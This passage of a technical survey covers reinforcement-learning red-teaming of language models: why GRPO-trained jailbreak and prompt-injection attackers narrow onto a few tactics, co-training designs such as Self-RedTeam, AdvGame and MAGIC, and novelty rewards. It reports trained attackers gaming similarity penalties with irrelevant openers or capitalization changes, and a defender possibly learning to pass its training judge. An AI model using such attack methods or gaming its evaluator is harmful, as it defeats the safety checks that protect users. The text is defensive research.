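Midway through the co-trained run, at most 16% of attacks used the most common opening. Those attacks succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. With s = 0.15, the formula gives an advantage of +0.28 for attacks with the common opening and −0.05 for the rest. Late in the run, about 85% of attacks used that opening and the success rates were 62% and 52%, which gives +0.03 and −0.17. The average advantages in Tava's records changed in much the same way. Over iterations 9 to 14, they were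 between +0.07 and +0.28 for attacks with the common opening and only slightly negative for the rest. Over iterations 17 to 21, they were near zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the rest.

GRPO therefore promotes a pattern while it is rare and, once it dominates, mostly makes the alternatives less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes a related shift for single outputs, from reinforcing successes when they are rare to penalizing failures when success is common. Late in a run, an unusual attack that fails lowers the probability of its family more than one that succeeds raises it.

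A variant of this explanation, that the narrowing comes from a few lucky attacks early on, does not fit the evidence well. An attack that is the only success in its group does get a very large advantage. But groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage in the first three updates of the earlier runs and only 2% to 8% in the last three, and the attackers kept narrowing. The early luck could still have had a lasting effect.

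The step from advantage to behavior is the weak point, because Tava never measured whether an update made a given successful attack more probable. If reinforcement works family by family, a family that is overrepresented among successes should gain share in the next iteration. The correlation between overrepresentation and growth was close to zero in the earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and higher in the newer ones (0.30 to 0.65). The seven families may be too coarse for this test, because an attacker can narrow within a family without changing the family's share.

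#### Row cap, update size and measurement

In each iteration, roughly 1,170 to 1,490 attacks carried a training signal, and the attacker trained on at most 512 of them. A selection that favored one kind of attack could have narrowed the attacker by itself. Tava rules out this cause because the program chose at random and the chosen attacks were about as varied as the full set, with a ratio of chosen-set to full-set diversity between 0.98 and 1.01.

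A few very large updates might also push the attacker into a narrow region that it leaves only slowly. The run with a frozen defender had two such updates at the start, when the attacker's average KL divergence from its starting model reached 192 and then 2,562, compared with less than 3 in most updates. Large updates are not necessary for narrowing, because the run with half the learning rate stayed at or below 1.2 through iteration 19 and still lost 30% of its spread by the end. But they could have made the frozen run narrow earlier, which is another reason for caution about the six-iteration delay. One piece of evidence against this is that the frozen run was more varied than the co-training run after iteration 2, with an ADR of 1.07 compared with 0.92.

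Halving the learning rate kept the attacks varied at iteration 12 mostly because the attacker had learned less by then. ADR was 0.995, but only 16% of the attacks succeeded. Once 40% to 60% succeeded, ADR averaged between 0.71 and 0.75.

Part of the measured decline in diversity is an artifact of the attacks growing longer. Correcting for length removes roughly half of the decline in the run at half the learning rate, but only about a tenth of it when the defender is frozen.

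### Why a small edge is enough

An edge of 10 points can be enough to make an attacker give up nearly everything else. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but Tava's weight on it was only β = 0.005. Suppose pattern A succeeds 60% of the time and pattern B 50%, and the untrained attacker uses A in 1% of its attacks and B in the other 99%. Switching entirely to A raises the expected success rate from 50.1% to 60%, a gain of 0.099. The KL divergence of that switch is ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6, so the penalty is 0.005 × 4.6 = 0.023, less than a quarter of the gain.

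The exact optimum is the one given earlier for the KL penalty, with r(y) now standing for the expected success of y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by adding a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

The solution makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and the constants cancel in the ratio between two patterns:

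π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

With an edge of 0.10 and β = 0.005, the last factor is e^20, or about 485 million. Odds of 99 to 1 against A become almost 5 million to 1 in its favor. This illustrates how weak the penalty is, but for several reasons it is not a prediction about Tava's attacker.

One is that GRPO does not aim at this optimum. It divides rewards by their standard deviation, and its usual penalty term has a different gradient from the KL divergence above. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policy at which GRPO would settle. For large groups it is

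π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − r̄)/(βσ)),

where r̄ is the average reward and σ its standard deviation. In the example, this takes A from 1% to about 98% of attacks. That is far short of 5 million to 1, but it would still look like collapse.

The same formula may help explain why Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker narrowed with β = 0.1, a penalty twenty times stronger. At that weight, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of A by only e^1 ≈ 2.7, which raises A from 1% to just under 3%. GRPO's formula raises it to 51%. Its penalty mainly discourages dropping attacks that the starting model favored, and only lightly discourages promoting rare ones. Their reward had several graded parts, so these numbers are only a rough guide to their runs.

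The factor of 485 million also depends on the attacker being able to choose how often to use each pattern but not to predict which of its texts will work. Tava's defender always chooses its most probable next token, so between defender updates a given text should either work every time or fail every time. An attacker that could tell which texts work would reach the optimum by dropping the failures and keeping the successful texts in their original proportions. A's odds against B would then improve by a factor of only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, because more of A's texts survive. Real attackers are probably somewhere between these two cases.

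*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a toy model to show how much this matters. The model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the first and last symbols match. Nine sequences earn it. But the model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. With β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. With β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The model collapsed onto sequences it could produce reliably, even though all nine earned the same reward. An attacker might similarly settle on crime novels because it can use that framing for any request with little risk of failure.

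Finite training also favors attacks that were already common. A pattern that the attacker uses 1% of the time appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 attacks, and GRPO can't reinforce it in the others. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result for reasoning models, that correct solutions with higher probability under the starting model are more likely to be reinforced and gain more probability when they are. An attacker could therefore lose variety even if all its successful patterns worked equally well.

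### The missing experiment

The tracing study gives good evidence that an attacker can narrow even when the defender does not adapt, and some evidence that defender updates delayed narrowing in this setup. It does not show that the reward alone causes narrowing, because every run used the same success-only reward.

Theory gives some support for blaming the reward. Like the work of Korbak and Perez, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies reward maximization itself as the source of the pressure to collapse. But results from other kinds of training are mixed, and the effect of a success reward seems to depend on the model that receives it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same kind of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In one line, this stage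 removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school math problems. In the other, it slightly increased diversity on most tasks, probably because an earlier stage of training had already removed most of the diversity that could be lost.

A direct test would be to train attackers from the same starting point with and without a reward for attacks that differ from others, using several seeds, and compare their diversity at equal success rates. Tava suggests this kind of intervention and some checks to accompany it that need fewer resources. Measuring the probability of a fixed set of attacks before and after each update would show whether the advantages make successful attacks more likely. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge, and against a second defender, would help show where the edge comes from. If it comes from the judge, a developer should fix the judge first, because a more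 varied attacker would still learn from the judge's errors.

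## Setting up the attacker and the defender

A developer building a co-training loop must make several choices before adding any reward for variety. The attacker and defender can share one set of weights or have separate ones. The attacker's reward can be the exact opposite of the defender's, or something else. The developer also has to give the defender an incentive to keep answering harmless requests.

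### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The model first follows the attacker's instructions, reasoning privately and then rewriting the seed as a disguised prompt. It then follows the defender's instructions and answers that prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

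The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses reward for doing the reverse. The attacker's reward for the round is the negative of the defender's. Half of the seeds are harmless, so the attacker can also win by making a harmless request look suspicious enough that the defender refuses it. A further reward keeps the attacker from turning harmful seeds into harmless prompts, or harmless seeds into harmful ones. Both roles update the same weights, so Liu and colleagues normalize the advantages separately for each role, which they found critical.

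### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Apart from the extra terms for format and faithfulness to the seed, this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that the defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one, and always 0 for a refusal. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe answer. The attacker could send only that prompt, leaving the defender with −1. But the defender could then get 0 by refusing everything, so the two strategies were not at equilibrium.

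The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, but in practice the attacker must write faithful rewrites in a fixed format. Liu and colleagues treat these requirements as constraints on the game, so the guarantee covers only attackers that meet them. A trained attacker that has settled on a few tricks tries far fewer kinds of prompts than the constraints allow. If it never writes a certain kind of prompt, training does not push the defender to answer that kind safely.

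*MAGIC* identifies another gap in the theorem, which constrains only the average reward for each prompt because language models sample their answers. For a prompt that the attacker doesn't send, a defender could give an unsafe answer 40% of the time, earn +1 the rest of the time, and still average +0.2. *MAGIC* therefore uses a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer it might give then earns at least as much as a refusal. This equilibrium is even harder to reach by training on a limited sample of attacks.

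Neither theorem guarantees a useful defender. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusing everything can be an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which the defender's best available reward is 0. A defender that always refuses earns 0, so it cannot do better, and the attacker cannot lower that reward. A defender that refuses malicious prompts and helps with everything else is also at equilibrium against this attacker. Both earn 0 on the prompts they receive, so the training reward does not favor the useful one.

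Self-RedTeam's defender won't necessarily learn to refuse everything, because half of the seeds are harmless and refusing those lowers its reward. Its usefulness comes from the training data and the refusal reward, not from the theorem.

AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' system, avoids the ambiguity by including a KL penalty in the game itself. If the players could set every probability freely, each would have a single best strategy and the game would have a single equilibrium. However, the defender's best strategy only reweights the answers of its starting model, so unsafe answers can become very rare but never impossible.

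### Separating the roles

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. If r is the defender's reward, the combined update from one attack and its answer is proportional to

r · (∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack)).

When the defender resists, r is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the defender fails, both effects reverse. The two roles share weights, so a step that improves the defender also changes the attacker. The size of that change depends on the inner product of the two roles' gradients. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model drifts into self-consistency, where the roles reach a compromise and the attacker stops searching for the defender's worst failures.

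The derivation shows only that this could happen. Any attacker trained by reinforcement learning becomes less likely to repeat attacks that failed, whether or not it shares weights with the defender. The inner product could have either sign, and the experiments compare finished models instead of measuring it.

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play freezes the base model and trains two adapters (small sets of added weights), one for the attacker and one for the defender. The larger adapters increase the model's size by about 2% to 3%. On 100 harmful requests against the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, the new attacker succeeded 35% of the time and Self-RedTeam's attacker 18%. With 7 billion parameters, the rates were 24% and 9%. Stronger adversarial pressure may not explain all of this gain. The smaller Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote comments about how to improve a prompt instead of writing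 one, and the new attackers' prompts were about three to four times as long as Self-RedTeam's.

How much separate adapters help the defender depends on model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they reduced the ASR on the DAN jailbreaks to 32.0%, compared with 60.3% for Self-RedTeam. At 14 billion parameters, the two methods were close on DAN (44.6% and 46.7%), and Self-RedTeam was better on HarmBench (5.6% against 9.3%). Adapters also restrict how far each role can move from the base model, so a fair test of separation would need a control in which both roles share one adapter. Training was sometimes unstable, and some runs ended with the model producing strings of exclamation marks.

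A more practical reason to separate the roles is that the developer can start the attacker from a model that is less likely to refuse. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, it refused to write 25% of the attacks it was asked for, while their Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. Paulus and colleagues use a copy of Llama with its refusals removed as the attacker, and *MAGIC* first fine-tunes its attacker on examples of attacks. A developer with a single shared model would have to start the defender from the same altered weights. Two full models need more memory than one, but adapters avoid most of the extra memory. TriPlay-RL, another 2026 system, adds an evaluator as a third role to stabilize training.

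### Why Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed varied

Liu and colleagues report that self-play produced attacks 17.8% more diverse, by embedding distance, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They also had GPT-4o sort each of about 250 attacks per attacker into one of 35 tactics. With the fixed defender, 86% of attacks used the same tactic, placing the request in a detailed narrative. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, but five tactics accounted for 99% of attacks.

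The 17.8% figure compares two trained attackers. Self-play raised the average distance only 4.1% above the untrained model's, from 0.832 to 0.866, so most of the advantage seems to come from the other attacker becoming less diverse. Even so, a small rise is very different from the 37% to 45% losses in Tava's co-trained runs, or from the collapse that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. No experiment has isolated the cause, so the explanations below are conjecture, though existing results make some of them less likely.

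Liu and colleagues compare attacks written from different seeds, so differences in topic can hide repeated tactics. Tava's main measure compares attacks on the same target behavior. This difference in measures can't fully explain the different results, because the distance between attacks on different behaviors also fell in Tava's co-trained run.

**The algorithm and the length of training.** Self-RedTeam generates one attack per seed and normalizes rewards over the whole batch, whereas GRPO compares several attacks on the same request. Self-RedTeam's 200 training steps are hard to compare with Tava's 24 larger updates. The attacker-only run of Liu and colleagues used Self-RedTeam's algorithm and diversity measure, and its diversity fell steadily, so neither the algorithm nor a short run is enough to prevent narrowing.

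**Defender updates.** Self-RedTeam's defender trains at every step and comes to block nearly all attacks. Tava's weaker defender still let more than half through late in the run. A defender that quickly learns to block whichever attacks the attacker favors could force it to try others, which seems the most plausible explanation for the variety. However, the comparison by Liu and colleagues changes two things at once, because in self-play the defender adapts and the attacker's weights also receive the defender's training. La Malfa and colleagues found that attacks from their separate adapters were about as similar to one another as Self-RedTeam's, which suggests that variety does not depend on sharing weights.

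**The attacker's strength.** Tava's attackers lost most of their variety once they succeeded often. Self-RedTeam's attacker succeeds less often as the defender improves, and its success rates against the untrained models are only 18% and 9%. It may have kept its variety because no attack worked well enough to be worth repeating. Its attacks still changed a good deal. The untrained model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 20.0 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on its own attacks.

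Two results suggest that updating the defender is not enough to keep the attacker diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, its attacks became less diverse than those of the attacker-only run, even though the defender was still adapting. In *MAGIC*, an attacker trained with GRPO from an ordinary instruction-tuned model shifted toward a few mechanisms, even though the defender was also learning. *MAGIC* used no KL penalty, which may have contributed. A useful experiment would vary only the number of defender steps per turn and compare the attackers' diversity at equal success rates.

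### What to reward

In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly. Paulus and colleagues point out that this includes making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to decline a harmful request. They therefore give the attacker a narrower goal. The attacker wins on a harmful seed if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed if the defender deflects the request. Gibberish no longer counts as a win, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

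AdvGame also replaces scores with the pairwise comparisons described earlier. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the seed always loses to one that doesn't. Both models learn from these comparisons through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The training data come from a running average of each model's recent weights, not from its newest version.

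Their ablations on Qwen2.5-7B show how much each part contributes. The figures are the percentages of test prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO and single scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| – attacker trained only to follow the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
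| – single scores instead of comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| – no running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate models and new goals. It does clearly better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on the other two tests. Comparisons and the running average matter more than the separate models, the new goals, or training the attacker to succeed.

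AdvGRPO, a system by Bullwinkel and colleagues, keeps scores but treats each kind of reward as a separate channel. The attacker has one channel for success and another for the quality of its prompt, including style. AdvGRPO normalizes each channel within its group, adds the results, and normalizes the sum over the batch.

Suppose four attacks have success scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and prompt scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. If the program added the scores before normalizing them, the advantages would be −1.09, −0.90, +0.90 and +1.09, and the prompt scores would hardly matter. If it normalizes each channel separately and adds them with equal weight, the four attacks get −2, 0, 0 and +2. The second attack, which failed, gets the same credit as the third, which succeeded. Separate channels keep a score with little variation from being ignored, but they also let a small difference in prompt style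 cancel out a success. A developer who wants varied attacks should therefore be careful about which styles the prompt score rewards.

Other rules in AdvGRPO block specific shortcuts. The attacker gets a prompt score of zero if its output looks like an answer to the harmful request, with code blocks or numbered lists. The defender gets zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, since switching languages can fool the judge.

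AdvGRPO trains its attacker alone before co-training begins, and *MAGIC* prepares its attacker with examples. The examples come from 440 harmful requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, including role play, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning that leads from each request to its rewrite. An attacker prepared this way, but without the ciphers and translations, used a broader mix of mechanisms during reinforcement learning than the examples contained. The attacker without this preparation narrowed its mix of mechanisms.

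### What a trained attacker adds

Training the attacker makes the loop slower and harder to run, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a better defender than fixed attacks do. The evidence that it does is mixed. In the AdvGame ablation, training the attacker to succeed halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and lowered it by about five points on DAN.

Liu and colleagues compared their full self-play method with a defender trained only on fixed prompts, with both also training on ordinary chat data. Self-play lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests by 4 to 19 points across all five base models, though its seeds came from the same dataset. On DAN, self-play was better only for the Llama model with its refusals removed, and worse by less than a point for the other four. Without the chat data, self-play helped the three Qwen models on DAN by 6 to 8 points, but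 not the standard Llama model. The gain on a different kind of jailbreak therefore depends on the rest of the training setup, even though the self-play attackers were more varied than the attacker-only baseline.

In *MAGIC*, by contrast, training the attacker made the defender answer more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The defender answered 12.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests when the attacker was frozen and 19.8% with the full method. The share of harmless requests it answered rose from 91.6% to 96.8% on WildJailbreak and from 81.2% to 94.5% on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. The attacker also rewrites harmless seeds, and the defender may have learned from these disguised harmless prompts to judge a request by more than its style.

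### One base model, several evaluations

Several groups have tested defenders built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same benchmarks. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent on HarmBench's set of precomputed jailbreaks and on DAN.

| Evaluation by | HarmBench: original model | HarmBench: Self-RedTeam | HarmBench: own defender | DAN: original model | DAN: Self-RedTeam | DAN: own defender |
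|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8 | 16.1 | (same) | 39.0 | 22.2 | (same) |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| *MAGIC* | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 32.7 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.3 | 42.3 | 38.3 |

The original model's ASR on DAN ranges from 33% to 61%, so figures from different rows can't be compared directly. The evaluations use different judges and probably differ in other details. Within each row, Self-RedTeam cuts the ASR on HarmBench by a third to a half. On DAN it makes a clear difference in two evaluations and almost none in the other two. AdvGRPO's defender also improved much less on DAN than on HarmBench.

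AdvGame's strong result on DAN does not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, AdvGame reduced the attack success rate on DAN only from 49.3% to 42.0%, while Self-RedTeam reached 32.3%. AdvGame was well ahead on HarmBench, however. Developers shouldn't assume that a recipe tuned on one model will protect another equally well against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The choice of judge may affect the measured ASR more after training than before it. On 320 undisguised HarmBench requests, *MAGIC* reports an ASR of about 25% for the original model with either Qwen3Guard or GPT-4o as the judge. For its trained defender, the ASR is 1.9% with Qwen3Guard, the classifier used in training, and 13.4% with GPT-4o. The defender may have learned to pass Qwen3Guard's checks, but Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different classifier, shows a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%). Liu and colleagues also found that a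 defender trained with Qwen3Guard still improved when WildGuard judged it. At a minimum, the final test should include a judge not used in training.

### Keeping the defender useful

All of these systems mix harmless requests into the defender's training, but the kind varies. Bullwinkel and colleagues use harmless requests as they are. Liu and colleagues divide their data into four equal parts: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the attacker's rewriting. Without the rewritten harmless requests, rewriting would be a reliable sign of harm, and the defender could refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak.

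*MAGIC* reports an ablation in which the defender trained without an attacker, on undisguised harmful requests. It answered 99.6% of XSTest's safe questions but only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that look like attacks. Other methods can produce the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Llama hardened by latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. It answered 82.4% of the WildJailbreak requests but only 0.4% of the XSTest questions. A developer who ran only one of these tests could miss severe over-refusal, so both belong in the regular checks during training.

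A defender that answers every harmless request can still become worse at conversation. Self-play reduced Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, from 36.9% to 21.0%. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues had the original model answer 30,000 harmless prompts and mixed its answers into training. This raised the win rate to 38.1%, but the attack success rate on DAN rose from 4.0% to 10.6%. The amount of chat data therefore affects safety as well, so a comparison of two attackers should hold it fixed.

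### Replaying past failures

A defender that trains only against the current attacker can lose its resistance to older attacks. Once the attacker stops using an attack, the defender gets no reward for resisting it, and later updates can undo what the defender learned. The attacker may return to the old attack, but if it has narrowed to a few kinds of attack, it may not, and the developer would not notice the loss.

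Safety Self-Play, in which one model again plays both roles, deals with this by storing past failures and training the defender on them again. Replay fits well with GRPO because an old attack that the defender still blocks on every attempt causes no update, and it affects training again only when some attempts fail. However, replay still uses computation on attacks that no longer work.

Replay could also make the defender's training data more varied. In Tava's co-trained run, hypothetical framing came to dominate the defender's attack examples, and mixing in failures from the early rounds would have brought back some of the other attack families. How much this would help is untested, and replay can't supply a family that the attacker never found.

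To check for forgetting, a developer can save both models at intervals and test every saved defender against every saved attacker. *MAGIC* does this with 320 HarmBench requests to track the progress of both sides. If a defender blocks the newest attacker but fails against an earlier one, it has forgotten something, and the developer can add the successful attacks to the replay store.

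## Rewarding the attacker for novelty

A success reward gives an attack as much credit the thousandth time as the first. One remedy is to add a reward for attacks that differ from those the attacker has already written. This works only as well as the test for difference, and trained attackers have found easy ways to pass most of the tests that researchers have tried.

### Curiosity-driven red teaming

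Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea from curiosity-driven exploration, a line of reinforcement learning in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations it has not met before. They added an entropy term to keep the attacker's choices random, and novelty terms to push it toward attacks it had not tried. For an attack y written in response to a prompt x, the attacker maximizes

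E[r(y) − λ_E · log π(y|x) + Σ λ_i · B_i(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(y) is a classifier's score for how toxic the target's reply is. The quantity −log π(y|x) is large when the attacker itself considered y improbable, and its average is the entropy of the attacker's output. The weights λ_E and λ_i set how much each extra term counts. The novelty terms B_i compare y with Y, the collection of all attacks written so far in the run:

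B_SelfBLEU(y) = −Σ_n SelfBLEU_Y(y, n)

B_cos(y) = −Σ_{y′ in Y} cos(φ(y), φ(y′))

The first sum penalizes an attack for sharing word sequences of several lengths n with earlier attacks. The other sum penalizes similarity in meaning, measured with an embedding model φ.

Unlike entropy, novelty depends on the attacker's past attacks. An attacker that keeps choosing evenly among the same ten attacks has a constant entropy of ln 10, but its novelty reward falls with every repeat.

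The experiments used very small models. The attacker was a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and in one task it added a few words to truncated film reviews to make another GPT-2 continue them with toxic text. The attacker rewarded for novelty found about as many successful attacks as one trained without that reward, and its attacks were more diverse by both word overlap and embedding distance. Against two models tuned to follow instructions, it also found a larger number of successful attacks.

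Hong and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. A stronger KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped, but less than the novelty rewards did at 0.7. The entropy term alone raised embedding distance slightly and did not change word overlap. Rewarding the attacker for drawing varied replies from the target did little to make the attacks more varied, since an old attack can draw a new reply.

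This is close to the experiment missing from Tava's studies, a comparison of attackers trained with and without a novelty reward at similar success rates. However, the diversity scores measure the same quantities the attacker was rewarded for improving. The classifier used to judge toxicity is also a concern. The curious attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies judged toxic from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, but one of the printed replies, which the classifier gave a 51% chance of being toxic, merely states that college football is not a real activity.

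### Varied goals and varied styles

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates generating varied goals from training an attacker to achieve them. A language model first writes a long list of goals, which is easy because the goals only have to be varied, not effective. Each goal has its own success criterion. If the goal is to make an assistant push daily exercise on the user, a grader checks whether the reply urges daily exercise, and the attacker's reward is the grader's probability of answering yes. An attacker that can achieve only one goal therefore gets no reward for the others.

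The attacker is trained on these goals by reinforcement learning, and writes five attacks in a row for each. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. From its second attempt on, it earns a reward for differing from the most similar earlier one:

R_div(y_t) = 1 − max over s < t of cos(φ_style(y_t), φ_style(y_s)).

To get φ_style, the program finds the directions spanned by the embeddings of all goals in the batch and removes them from the attack's embedding. The result should reflect the attack's style and little of its goal. Song and colleagues later applied a similar correction when measuring variety.

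Penalizing an attack for its similarity to the single most similar earlier attack, instead of summing over all earlier attacks, keeps the attacker from being rewarded for repeating a rare trick. Suppose 99 earlier attacks use one trick and one uses another. Similarity is 1 within a trick and 0 between tricks. Under Hong and colleagues' cosine term, repeating the common trick brings a penalty of 99, while repeating the rare one brings a penalty of only 1. Under the maximum, neither repeat earns any novelty reward. However, Beutel and colleagues compare an attack only with earlier attempts at the same goal, so an attacker could cycle through the same five styles for every goal and lose no reward.

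They multiply the rewards for success, difference and length, so a novel attack that fails earns very little. The first attempt has no earlier attempts to differ from, so a reward for resembling an example attack replaces the difference reward. The length term penalizes long attacks. Without it, the attacker raised its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

The table shows how well attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 did at jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo. Each figure for a trained attacker is an average over three runs.

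| Attacker | Attacks that succeed | Embedding distance | Distance in style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attack each | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, five attacks, difference reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with difference in style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

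Success in the curiosity runs had a spread of 42 points, so their row is only a rough guide. Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found that those from the curious attacker were fairly uniform, despite its higher scores.

The generated goals contributed less than the design suggests, because half of the success reward came from a general moderation classifier and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy that. The attacker that wrote one attack per goal met the goal's specific criterion 15% of the time, and the two that wrote five met it 3% of the time. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, the criterion was the only measure of success, and the trained attackers met it on 32% to 42% of attempts. Restricting the difference reward to style in that experiment raised the distance in style from 0.50 to 0.62, but an attacker with no difference reward scored 0.56, with a spread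 of 0.15 between runs.

### How attackers game the reward

The clearest evidence that novelty rewards can fail comes from RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker that Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) describe in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Without a similarity penalty, it converged on the same pattern for every target behavior. Wen and colleagues then retrained it with different similarity measures as penalties. The table shows how similar the resulting attacks were, so lower numbers mean more variety.

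| Measure penalized in training | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Word overlap and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini's judgment | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Every attacker greatly improved on the measure it trained against, and none lost more than three points of ASR. Wen and colleagues read the attacks and found that the attacker penalized for word overlap had changed its capitalization and wording. The one penalized for embedding similarity opened each attack with a different irrelevant question, which changed the embedding, and then gave the same instruction as before. Both still relied on one strategy, which is why the added variety lowered ASR so little.

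Asking a language model to judge similarity did not solve the problem either, because GPT-4o-mini rated the attacks with the irrelevant questions as almost completely different from one another. A length penalty like Beutel and colleagues' would discourage such questions, but not the use of capital letters. However, RL-Hammer found different strategies when trained with different random seeds, so training several attackers may produce some variety without any novelty reward.

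### Why token entropy is not strategic variety

An entropy bonus avoids defining similarity altogether, since it only asks the attacker to keep its choice of words uncertain. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, use one to solve a somewhat different problem. A strong defense blocks nearly every early attack, and an attacker trained with GRPO then overfits to its few lucky successes and stops exploring before it has found anything reliable. They add a bonus proportional to the entropy H whenever H falls below a cap, with a coefficient that depends on the average reward r̄:

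c(r̄) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) · (τ − r̄)/τ if r̄ < τ, and c(r̄) = c_min otherwise.

Without the cap, the novelty bonus would dominate early in training, when the attacker earns little other reward, and the attacker would drift into incoherent text.

With the bonus, attacks against an 8-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections succeeded 87% of the time on average across 13 benchmarks. Without it, they succeeded 9% of the time, even though the program still gave extra weight to rare successes. But the bonus's coefficient drops to its minimum once attacks succeed often enough, which is when the bonus is most needed to keep an attacker from settling on one successful trick.

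Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the same kind of bonus on their jailbreak attacker, but only for the first five tokens, where the attacker commits to a framing. With their settings (c_min = 0.01, c_max = 0.1, τ = 0.8), the coefficient falls from 0.078 at an average reward of 0.2 to 0.01 at 0.8 and above. Raising c_max from 0.1 to 0.15 was enough to make the entropy explode and the attacks incoherent.

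They also tried on-policy entropy-flow optimization, which estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects cancel. The three attackers below differ only in how the training program controlled entropy.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
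| Attacks that succeed | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
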